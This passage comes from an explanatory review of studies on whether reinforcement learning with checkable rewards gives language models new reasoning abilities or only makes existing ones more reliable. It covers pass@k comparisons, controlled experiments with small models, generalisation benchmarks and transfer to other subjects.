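Dragoi and colleagues tested models on five kinds of problem in versions unlike those used for training. The base model solved 14.9% of them with a pass rate of at least 20%, compared with 22.7% for a model trained with GRPO. At a pass rate of at least 80%, the base model solved 1.1% and the trained model 12.0%. The base model's wide reach is therefore very unreliable. But a high threshold measures reliability, which both sides agree that training improves, so we can't tell from these figures whether training reached new problems.

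Wen and colleagues tried to exclude lucky answers by using a version of pass@k in which an attempt succeeds only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had another language model check each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as usual. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The difference was much less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and training did not improve results on Minerva. Minerva contains many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

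They also explain how rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. In large groups, the average GRPO advantage of an attempt with sound reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β. If $p_c$ = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average advantage is +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for faulty reasoning. The argument fails on problems where a particular mistake usually happens to give the right answer.

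The main weakness of this evidence is that the checker, a model with 8 billion parameters, can make mistakes, although Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its judgements by hand. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions themselves, for problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and to five of six on AIME 2024, excluding an ambiguous case. The samples are small, but they show that many of the base model's rare successes came from sound reasoning.

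Programming is a better check than mathematics, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up in programming too. However, Wen and colleagues cite a model trained by another team that kept its advantage on a set of recent programming problems. Lucky answers therefore explain only part of the catching up in mathematics.

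### A model with known training data

Nobody outside the laboratory that trained a large base model knows exactly what was in its training data, so it is hard to say which skills are new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch. Each model had 100 million parameters and was trained only on generated word problems, such as ones about animals in zoos or schools in a city. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty.

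1. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of problems with 2 to 10 operations and their worked solutions.
2. Reinforcement learning with GRPO used 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.
3. Tests covered problems with 2–10, 11–14 and 15–20 operations.

An attempt on these tests counted as correct only if the final answer and every intermediate quantity were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

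Before reinforcement learning, the model solved nearly all problems with 2–10 operations within 128 attempts, some of those with 11–14, and almost none with 15–20. On the easiest group, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range of problems was used for training. This matches what Yue and colleagues found. On both harder groups, training on problems with 11–14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points.

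The result depended on which problems the model trained on. Rewards rose during training on problems with 9–12 or 11–14 operations, but stalled on 7–10, where the model had little left to learn, and on 17–20, where it almost never succeeded. Training on 11–14 operations, at the edge of the model's competence, also helped with problems longer than any it had seen. It raised the probability that the model gave to correct solutions with 15–20 operations more than training on 17–20 did.

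Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that this reconciles the two sides. In their account, standard mathematics and programming benchmarks resemble text that large models have already seen, so the base model can solve most of the problems given enough attempts, and pass@k has little room to rise. This explanation fits the results, but no one can check it directly without knowing what the large models were trained on. The long problems in their experiment combine the same few arithmetic operations, so the model learned to solve larger problems reliably, but the experiment doesn't test whether it could discover a new method.

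They also studied how much prior exposure a model needs to a new context, meaning a new kind of story with the same underlying arithmetic. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on problems with 2–20 operations in a familiar context. The table shows what else they trained it on and whether reinforcement learning then made it good at problems in the new context.

| New context in pretraining | New context in reinforcement learning | Result in the new context |
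|---|---|---|
| None, or 0.1% with 2 operations | 50% | No transfer |
| 1% with 2 operations | 50% | Transfer, even to problems with 20 operations |
| 1% with 2 operations | 0–1% | Very little transfer |
| 1% with 2 operations | 10% | Pass@128 rises by more than 76 points |
| 0.1% with 2–20 operations | 0% | Substantial transfer |

When the pretraining data included only two-operation examples of the new context, 1% exposure was enough but 0.1% was not. But 0.1% was enough when the examples covered the full range of difficulty, even if reinforcement learning never used the new context. The threshold therefore depends on what the examples contain as well as how many there are. It may also depend on model size, since 1% of this pretraining data is about 100 million tokens, while 0.1% of a large model's data can be billions.

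With a fixed computing budget, the researchers got better results when they used part of it for ordinary next-word training on solved problems of 11–14 operations before starting reinforcement learning. On the longest problems, this combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised pass@1 on those problems by another 4 to 5 points.

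### From no successes to nearly all

Sun and colleagues started with harder problems, which the base model never solved. They used Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A solution is essentially a small program. They invented a new text language for these programs and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions. In the main experiment, the factory had to accept any robot whose tape contained a given pattern of colours, such as green-green-red-blue-blue.

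The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a pass@128 of 0% on the 100 test puzzles. All 12,800 attempts failed, which puts its average pass rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. As expected, GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward produced no improvement. Sun and colleagues then trained the model in two stages.

1. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed, so a partly correct program earned something. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, and the model still almost never wrote a fully correct program.
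2. From there, they switched to a pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the rate shot up to nearly 100%.

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, a term for abrupt improvement after a long period without visible progress, and interpret it as the moment when the model discovered the key strategy. But gradual learning could look much the same if the early progress was too small to see. When the pass rate p is tiny, the number of successes to learn from is proportional to p. In a simple model, each success also raises p by an amount proportional to p, so the pass rate grows at a rate proportional to p². A rise from 0.1% to 1% then takes about ten times as long as a rise from 1% to 10%.

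Either way, the trained model solved every test puzzle within the allowed attempts, which is much stronger evidence of a new ability than a few extra points on a benchmark. But training required a checker that could detect when a program was partly right. Test cases can do this, but an answer key for a mathematics problem usually can't. Even with graded rewards, the model never wrote a fully correct program for a harder kind of Manufactoria puzzle.

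Practice on some related puzzles could replace the graded rewards. The model learned the main task after practising on another kind of pattern matching, but not after practising on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary digits and compared numbers. This is further evidence that what easy and hard problems share can matter more than how difficult they are.

A second experiment tested how far new skills would generalise by training the model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving shapes. After practising features such as rotating containers and gravity separately, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them in new ways, compared with almost none before. It did worse as the individual simulations became harder. It still solved almost none of the problems that required a different kind of insight, such as recognising starting conditions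 that make the motion repeat forever.

### How few choices separate the two models

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined individual solutions to find where a trained model departs from its base model. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO on 120 AIME problems. Training raised the average pass rate from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The method writes a solution using both models at once. At each position, it compares each model's most likely token. If the tokens match, the base model continues as usual; otherwise, the method uses the trained model's choice. The tokens differed at only about 4% of positions, yet the combined solver reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the improvement from training.

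Part of the effect came from the first word. The trained model almost always began with "Alright", and making the base model start the same way raised its pass rate to 13.2%. The later choices contributed more but were hard to imitate. Using the base model's most likely token at the same later positions gave only 14.7%. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that made the base model write "Wait" at set points cut its pass rate to 4.5%. Three-quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful solutions were ordinary changes of wording.

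The combined solver's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's, so even 4% is about 250 choices per solution. Each choice also changes everything that follows it. The result shows that the base model can write most of a good solution when something else steers it, but not that it could easily have found the solution alone.

A larger run with hundreds of attempts per problem gave the following results.

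| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Combined | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the trained model at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combined solver did better than the trained model, apparently because it kept more of the base model's variety, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model had therefore learned useful choices that its own pass@256 did not reflect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say this doesn't prove that the trained model had found solutions unavailable to the base model, since the combined solver is a different system from either.

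They also tested the training-free method from *Reasoning with Sampling*. It recovered only 18% to 27% of the improvement from training on MATH problems, depending on the model, and brought no consistent gain on AIME. Favouring solutions that already have a high probability under the base model is thus a poor substitute for reinforcement learning on hard problems. This result is still compatible with the selection view, because reinforcement learning favours solutions that earn rewards, and these can have a very low probability under the base model.

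### Which disagreements remain

Much of the conflict between studies comes from their choice of tasks. On standard benchmarks, base models can solve most problems given enough attempts, so they catch up with trained models. They fall behind on longer or unfamiliar problems, which they rarely solve. Tool-use tasks seem to belong to this second group. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained model's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts. Training mainly improved how the model used the information it had retrieved, and the gains came on tasks that required combining several steps.

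The training algorithm also matters. *CurveRL* (2026) changes how much weight each problem gets during training. When models were allowed many attempts per problem, those trained with ordinary GRPO did worse than the base model by varying amounts, while those trained with the new method did better than the base model in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark. Together with Zhou's results, this suggests that losing rare solutions is a flaw of common training methods and that reinforcement learning can avoid it.

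Some gains depend on outside help, so it can be misleading to credit them to the loop. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models. They then added a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems in each of three rounds, ten that the model solved only after dozens of attempts and ten slightly too hard for it to solve. With this small amount of help, pass@256 finished 9.8 points above the base models'.

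One disagreement is partly about what "could not solve" means. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so the base model's chance of producing a correct solution is hardly ever exactly zero. Qu points out that no finite number of attempts can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. Yue and colleagues accept that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would eventually contain the answer. It is more useful to ask whether training makes a problem solvable that the base model would miss within any practical number of attempts. Training did this on the Manufactoria puzzles and the longer arithmetic problems.

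It is still unclear whether training with only an answer key lets a model solve difficult mathematics problems that the starting model could not. *Ring-Zero* reports that the range of problems the model can solve expands early in training and then stops expanding. Yue and colleagues report that this range shrinks, while Wen and colleagues find a lasting advantage for the trained model on two benchmarks when they exclude solutions with faulty reasoning. A decisive test would need a large model with known training data, problems whose solutions cannot be verified by a short answer alone, and enough attempts by the base model to measure how rarely it succeeds.

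## Whether the gains carry over to other kinds of problem

Developers train language models on mathematics and programming partly because the answers are easy to check, but they also want models to be good at work that can't be checked automatically. Through the training loop, a solver can learn to solve larger problems of the kind it practised, such as 100-digit sums or Knights and Knaves puzzles with more people. Gains usually shrink as problems become less like the training ones, at a rate that depends on the training method and the base model.

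### Harder versions, combined skills and new methods

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested separately whether gains from training carry over to larger problems, new combinations and new methods. Their benchmark has 40 problem generators covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. Each generator has a difficulty setting, and a program works out the answers. In each experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems and then tested it for one of the three kinds of carry-over.

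- Harder versions. The model practises on levels 1 and 2 and takes its test at level 3. One pair of problems asks for the number of rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, and then of a twelve-sided figure.
- Combined skills. The model practises two skills separately, such as finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the highest common factor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.
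- New methods. A training problem asks how many five-letter strings three c's, two a's and two t's can make. Working through the six possible mixtures of letters gives 130. The test asks for the number of strings of length n, given n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Listing cases no longer works, but there are 3ⁿ strings in all and only three of them use a letter too often, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

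The table gives some of the results. "Familiar" problems are new ones of the kind used in training.

| Test | Familiar problems | Unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|
| Harder logic puzzles | 30% → 91% | 30% → 83% |
| Harder geometry | up 31 points | up 8 points |
| Combined skills | often above 69% after training | usually up less than 6 points |
| New method, matrix rank | up 56 points | 70% → 40% |
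| New method, most other tests | large gains | near 0% after training |

In a summary with the same title, Dziri (2025) reports average gains of 38 points on familiar problems and 19 points on moderately harder ones. About half of the improvement therefore carried over to the next level of difficulty, but the gains did not extend to every harder level. On highest-common-factor problems, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, even when Sun and colleagues extended the training to level 4.

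Combining skills worked best when the skills were closely related. The two most successful pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points on combined problems, and replacing either skill with a similar one greatly reduced or removed the gain. This fits Qu's finding that joining steps is a skill in itself, since the OMEGA training sets contained no combined problems.

The model clearly improved on only one of the new-method tests, by 10 points. When the researchers read its solutions, they found that it was still using the old method, which happened to work on some of the simpler problems. On matrix rank, training made the model much better at familiar problems and much worse at those that needed a different approach. It had apparently learned to use the familiar method even where that method was unsuitable.

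These experiments were small. Training on a thousand problems from one or two generators makes it easy to identify what the model practised, but it also makes the model more likely to rely on one method. Broader training might still help.

Sun and colleagues also found a reason why larger problems are harder than the number of steps would suggest. They examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on matrix rank, which a solver can work out by a fixed procedure. Calculation made up about 65% of the reasoning text at level 1 but less than 40% by level 7, as guesses about the answer took its place. R1's calculations were more accurate at the higher levels, so it was failing partly because it stopped doing the steps. An estimate that multiplies the success rates of individual steps leaves this out.

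### Follow-up experiments

OMEGA's new-method test is fairly insensitive to gains from reinforcement learning. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) checked 100 of the test's problems and found that a 7-billion-parameter base model already solved 42, while no version of the model solved another 34. Reinforcement learning could show a gain on only the remaining 24 or so, so an average over all 100 would make even a substantial effect look small.

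The same paper tested whether models trained on puzzles could combine skills. Ordinary reinforcement learning left pass@32 unchanged at 56%. A variant that encouraged novel reasoning reached 60%, but that is only four more problems solved out of a sample of 100.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) suggests that what a model learns before reinforcement learning matters too. The experiment used two sets of 50,000 correct solutions to OMEGA problems, one with varied solution steps and one with similar steps. Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model were each trained on one set and then given identical GRPO training. On 500 separate problems that combined or transformed skills, the copy trained on varied solutions reached a pass@64 of 45.4%, compared with 39.4% for the other. However, the GRPO training included problems from the same unfamiliar categories as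 the test, so the experiment shows how well the earlier training prepared the model to learn new material, not whether its skills transfer without practice.

Results for combining skills are better on other benchmarks. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding only the final output improved results on several tests of new combinations, and that a right-or-wrong reward worked about as well as a more detailed one. The improvement came partly from weakening the model's bias towards combinations that were common in its training data. These models had therefore seen some combinations during training, unlike the models in the OMEGA experiment, which may explain much of the difference in results.

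*Wan-R1* (2026) provides more evidence that the learning method affects transfer to larger problems. It trained models that generate video to find routes through easy mazes, then tested them on harder ones. On ordinary mazes, the model trained with GRPO scored 97.0% on easy mazes and 57.2% on hard ones. A model fine-tuned on example solutions scored 40.1% and 6.0%. The GRPO model lost more points but kept about 59% of its score, compared with about 15% for the fine-tuned model.

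### Transfer between finely graded levels

In 2024, some researchers were optimistic about training on easy problems alone. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reviews their work. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Another team found that fine-tuning a model on easy problems didn't always help it solve harder ones, but that a reward model (a network trained to score answers) could apply what it learned from easy problems to harder ones.

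Those studies relied at least partly on human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues instead estimated difficulty from the published results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. The model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the two are equal, and a 73% chance when θ is one unit higher than β. The formula is fitted to all the results at once, so a question counts as hard if even strong models tend to get it wrong.

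This measure was only loosely related to the human ones. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. A set of questions that people consider hard can therefore include many that are easy for models, which would make transfer from easy to hard look better than it is.

Kordi and colleagues divided each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty. They fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. The gains were largest in neighbouring groups and shrank with distance, sometimes until the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest group improved on other easy questions, but its results fell quickly from the middle of the difficulty range upwards. Training on hard questions didn't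 reliably help with easy ones either.

This is weaker evidence against the loop than it may seem. The models learned from ready-made answers rather than from their own checked attempts. The training sets were also small, with about 130 questions in each MATH group and 75 in each group of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. And the loop moves up in small steps, and Kordi and colleagues found the most transfer between neighbouring difficulty levels.

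In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with GRPO, training a separate model on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH problems. Models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, but those trained on easy problems did less well on hard ones. On level 1 problems, the model trained on level 1 beat the average of the other four by 2.6 points, while the level 5 model's lead on level 5 problems was 9.1 points. The overall averages barely show these differences, since all five fell between 78.6% and 80.1%.

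### When held-out questions are too similar

Researchers usually measure generalisation by testing a model on questions kept out of its training set. Chen and colleagues checked how informative this test is by training one copy of a model on the usual training questions and another on the test questions. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with GRPO.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
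|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Practising on the exact questions in the test gave almost no advantage, but the choice of questions mattered much more when the model was fine-tuned on written solutions. On MATH, it scored 64.2% after fine-tuning on solutions from the test set and 42.0% after fine-tuning on solutions from the training set, both below its starting score of 68.8%.

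Chen and colleagues conclude that the training and test questions are so alike that the held-out questions can't show whether a model generalises. The training and test scores may instead match because GRPO is bad at memorising answers and the model learned something it could use on any question of that type. Using a tenth of the MATH training questions was enough to reach 73.6%, which suggests that training mostly made the model more reliable at things it could already do. Either way, a good score on held-out questions is weak evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar ones.

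To test transfer more directly, they pooled 44,785 questions from these benchmarks and used another neural network to measure the questions' similarity in meaning. They trained models on 2,000 closely related questions and tested them on five sets of 80 questions, each less similar to the training set than the last.

| Model | Nearest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
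| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The figures are percentage-point changes from the untrained model. Both models gained less at each step and ended with a loss. On 80 questions, a loss of 2.5 points is two questions, so the steady decline is better evidence than the final loss. Similarity in meaning is only a rough guide to whether two questions require the same reasoning.

In their last test, Chen and colleagues changed a rule in each problem. For example, a problem might state that addition comes before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but 41.2% on altered ones, and it sometimes ignored the new rule and used the usual one. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model recites what it has memorised. They may well be right, but the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement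 learning caused the weakness, because it didn't compare the model before and after training.

### Losing ground on other mathematics questions

Training can make a model worse even on problems fairly similar to those it trained on. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*) ran the STaR loop on three models of 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, using questions from GSM8K or MATH. Accuracy at first rose on the kind of questions used for training but generally fell on two other mathematics sets, MAWPS and SAT-Math. The gains began to disappear with further rounds.

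Yuan and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' layers, the successive stages that process text. They estimated how important each layer was for solving MATH problems. The early and late layers mattered most, but the loop changed the middle layers most. When the model's developers trained a version of it on a large amount of real mathematical text, the early and late layers changed most. Yuan and colleagues infer that the loop had led the models to memorise their training data. This evidence is suggestive, but the two kinds of training differed enormously in scale, and a layer can change a lot without much effect on the model's behaviour.

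Their remedy is to average the weights of the trained model with those of the original after each round. In simplified form, the merged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{original}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

with α set to 0.5. The full method also discards a random selection of the changes made by training and enlarges the rest to compensate. Merging generally restored accuracy on the other question sets while keeping the gains on familiar ones. There was an exception. The smallest model had risen from 12.8% to 62.9% on MAWPS after training, and merging reduced that gain slightly.

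### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not made matching gains in other areas. The training method predicted whether gains carried over better than the model's size or family did. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while models fine-tuned on written solutions often lost some.

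Those models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics questions, either with GRPO and an answer key or by fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger model.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned on solutions | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
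| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

Fine-tuning on solutions and GRPO worked about equally well for mathematics, science and planning. Fine-tuning made the model worse at programming and following instructions, while GRPO improved its programming and preserved its ability to follow instructions. Some of the largest gains may have little to do with reasoning. A base model hasn't been trained to answer questions in a particular format, which could partly explain its very low scores on ACPBench and CoQA.

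The difference probably arises because GRPO trains a model on its own attempts, which keeps it close to its original behaviour. Huan and colleagues found that GRPO changed the model's word probabilities much less than fine-tuning did, and that many of the changes were to words that link steps of reasoning, such as "But" and "So". But the models in Yuan and colleagues' experiment also learned from their own solutions and still got worse on other questions. Those models were smaller and learned only from successes, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

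The encouraging result for GRPO also depends on the base model. Cheng and colleagues used the same mathematics questions to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not all of its other results. The fine-tuned Qwen model also beat both GRPO-trained versions on GPQA Diamond, so GRPO wasn't always the better method.

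Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified model in which a solver picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours the strategies that worked on similar training problems and removes the others, without changing how often the remaining ones are used relative to each other. Suppose that on a new problem the base model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that training supports A and B equally but not C. After training, the model uses A 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% and C never. This helps if only B works on the new problem, but if only C works, the model can no longer solve it.

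This could explain why training on mathematics helps with some tasks and harms others, and it also fits the drop on OMEGA's matrix-rank test. The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't be used to tell whether training ever adds a new one. Cheng and colleagues looked for signs of new strategies in solutions to 240 questions, with 16 attempts by each model at each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts. On one programming question, every base-model solution compared all pairs of positions, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used binary search, which is much faster. The base model could presumably already use binary search, and might have done so here with more attempts.

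Transfer between subjects probably depends heavily on what the base model already knows. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiment with known training data, about 1% exposure to a new context was enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Nobody has comparable figures for how much law, planning or conversation was in Qwen's and Gemma's training data.

### Frontier systems in 2026

The models trained in these experiments were all small compared with the best systems of late 2026, which have solved a far wider range of problems. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same month, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. According to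 Scott Aaronson's essay *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. OMEGA therefore doesn't show that language models can't find new methods.

Progress has also been fast on work with no answer key. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

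Success still varies a great deal between tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed 79% of research tasks without help when the work was monitoring training runs, but only 25% when it was writing the code that serves finished models to users.

These results show wide capability, but they can't be credited to the bootstrapping loop alone. A finished system's performance also depends on its pretraining data, its size, the solutions and judgements people supplied, the tools it can use and how much computing it gets for each problem. When a company doesn't disclose how it trained a system, outsiders can't separate these contributions. For example, a new proof might come from a strategy the model learned through reinforcement learning, or from a very long search using strategies it already had.

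### Does checkable skill become general judgement?

In forum discussions about OpenAI's o1 and its successors in 2024 and 2025, people disagreed about whether training on checkable problems would help with other kinds of problem. Some argued that a model that practises mathematics learns to plan, notice mistakes and try another approach. These habits are useful for almost anything, so enough practice would eventually produce good general judgement. Others argued that a model learns whatever its checker rewards, so it would become superb at mathematics and programming while its judgement in other areas stayed much the same. If they are right, the self-reinforcing cycle that Gwern described might soon stall.

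In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most direct tests of these views. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying both the subject and the reward. One kind of reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. The other came from a reward model, trained on human preferences, that scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use another language model to judge the quality of open-ended responses.

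| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Several subjects, answer check | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics problems greatly improved the model's programming, even though the training set contained almost no programming problems. It also made the model much better at conversation, which is hard to reconcile with the view that training improves only the skill practised. But the improvement in conversation levelled off far below what training on conversation achieved. Using more problems with checkable answers didn't close the gap, since another team's model, trained on 46 times as many questions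 from several subjects, scored only 30.3% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval.

Neither view predicts the last row, where the model trained on conversation did almost as well at mathematics as the model trained on mathematics, although it was never given a correct answer. Most of the gains on checkable tasks also appeared with only 1,000 prompts. Perhaps the base model already had much of this ability, and several kinds of training can bring it out. If so, some of the apparent transfer from mathematics to programming doesn't come from anything learned from mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the reward model has learned to recognise correct reasoning and so rewards it indirectly.

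Conversation benchmarks measure judgement imperfectly. A judge may favour the same style of writing as the reward model, although the gap on Arena-Hard remained (77.0% against 62.8%) after a correction for length and formatting. These benchmarks also use short exchanges and don't measure whether a model can choose a worthwhile research question or recognise that a long project is going wrong.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer, and the rise to 41.3% is hard to reconcile with a forecast that models would improve only where answers can be checked. OpenAI's figures don't fit that forecast well either. Its agents did worse at writing code, which a computer can test, than at monitoring training runs, which seems to require more judgement, though the two kinds of task may differ in difficulty for other reasons. Those who expected skills to stay local could still be right about the loop itself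 if the companies made their gains on open-ended work by training on human judgements of it. Yin and colleagues' results show that such training works, at least for conversation.
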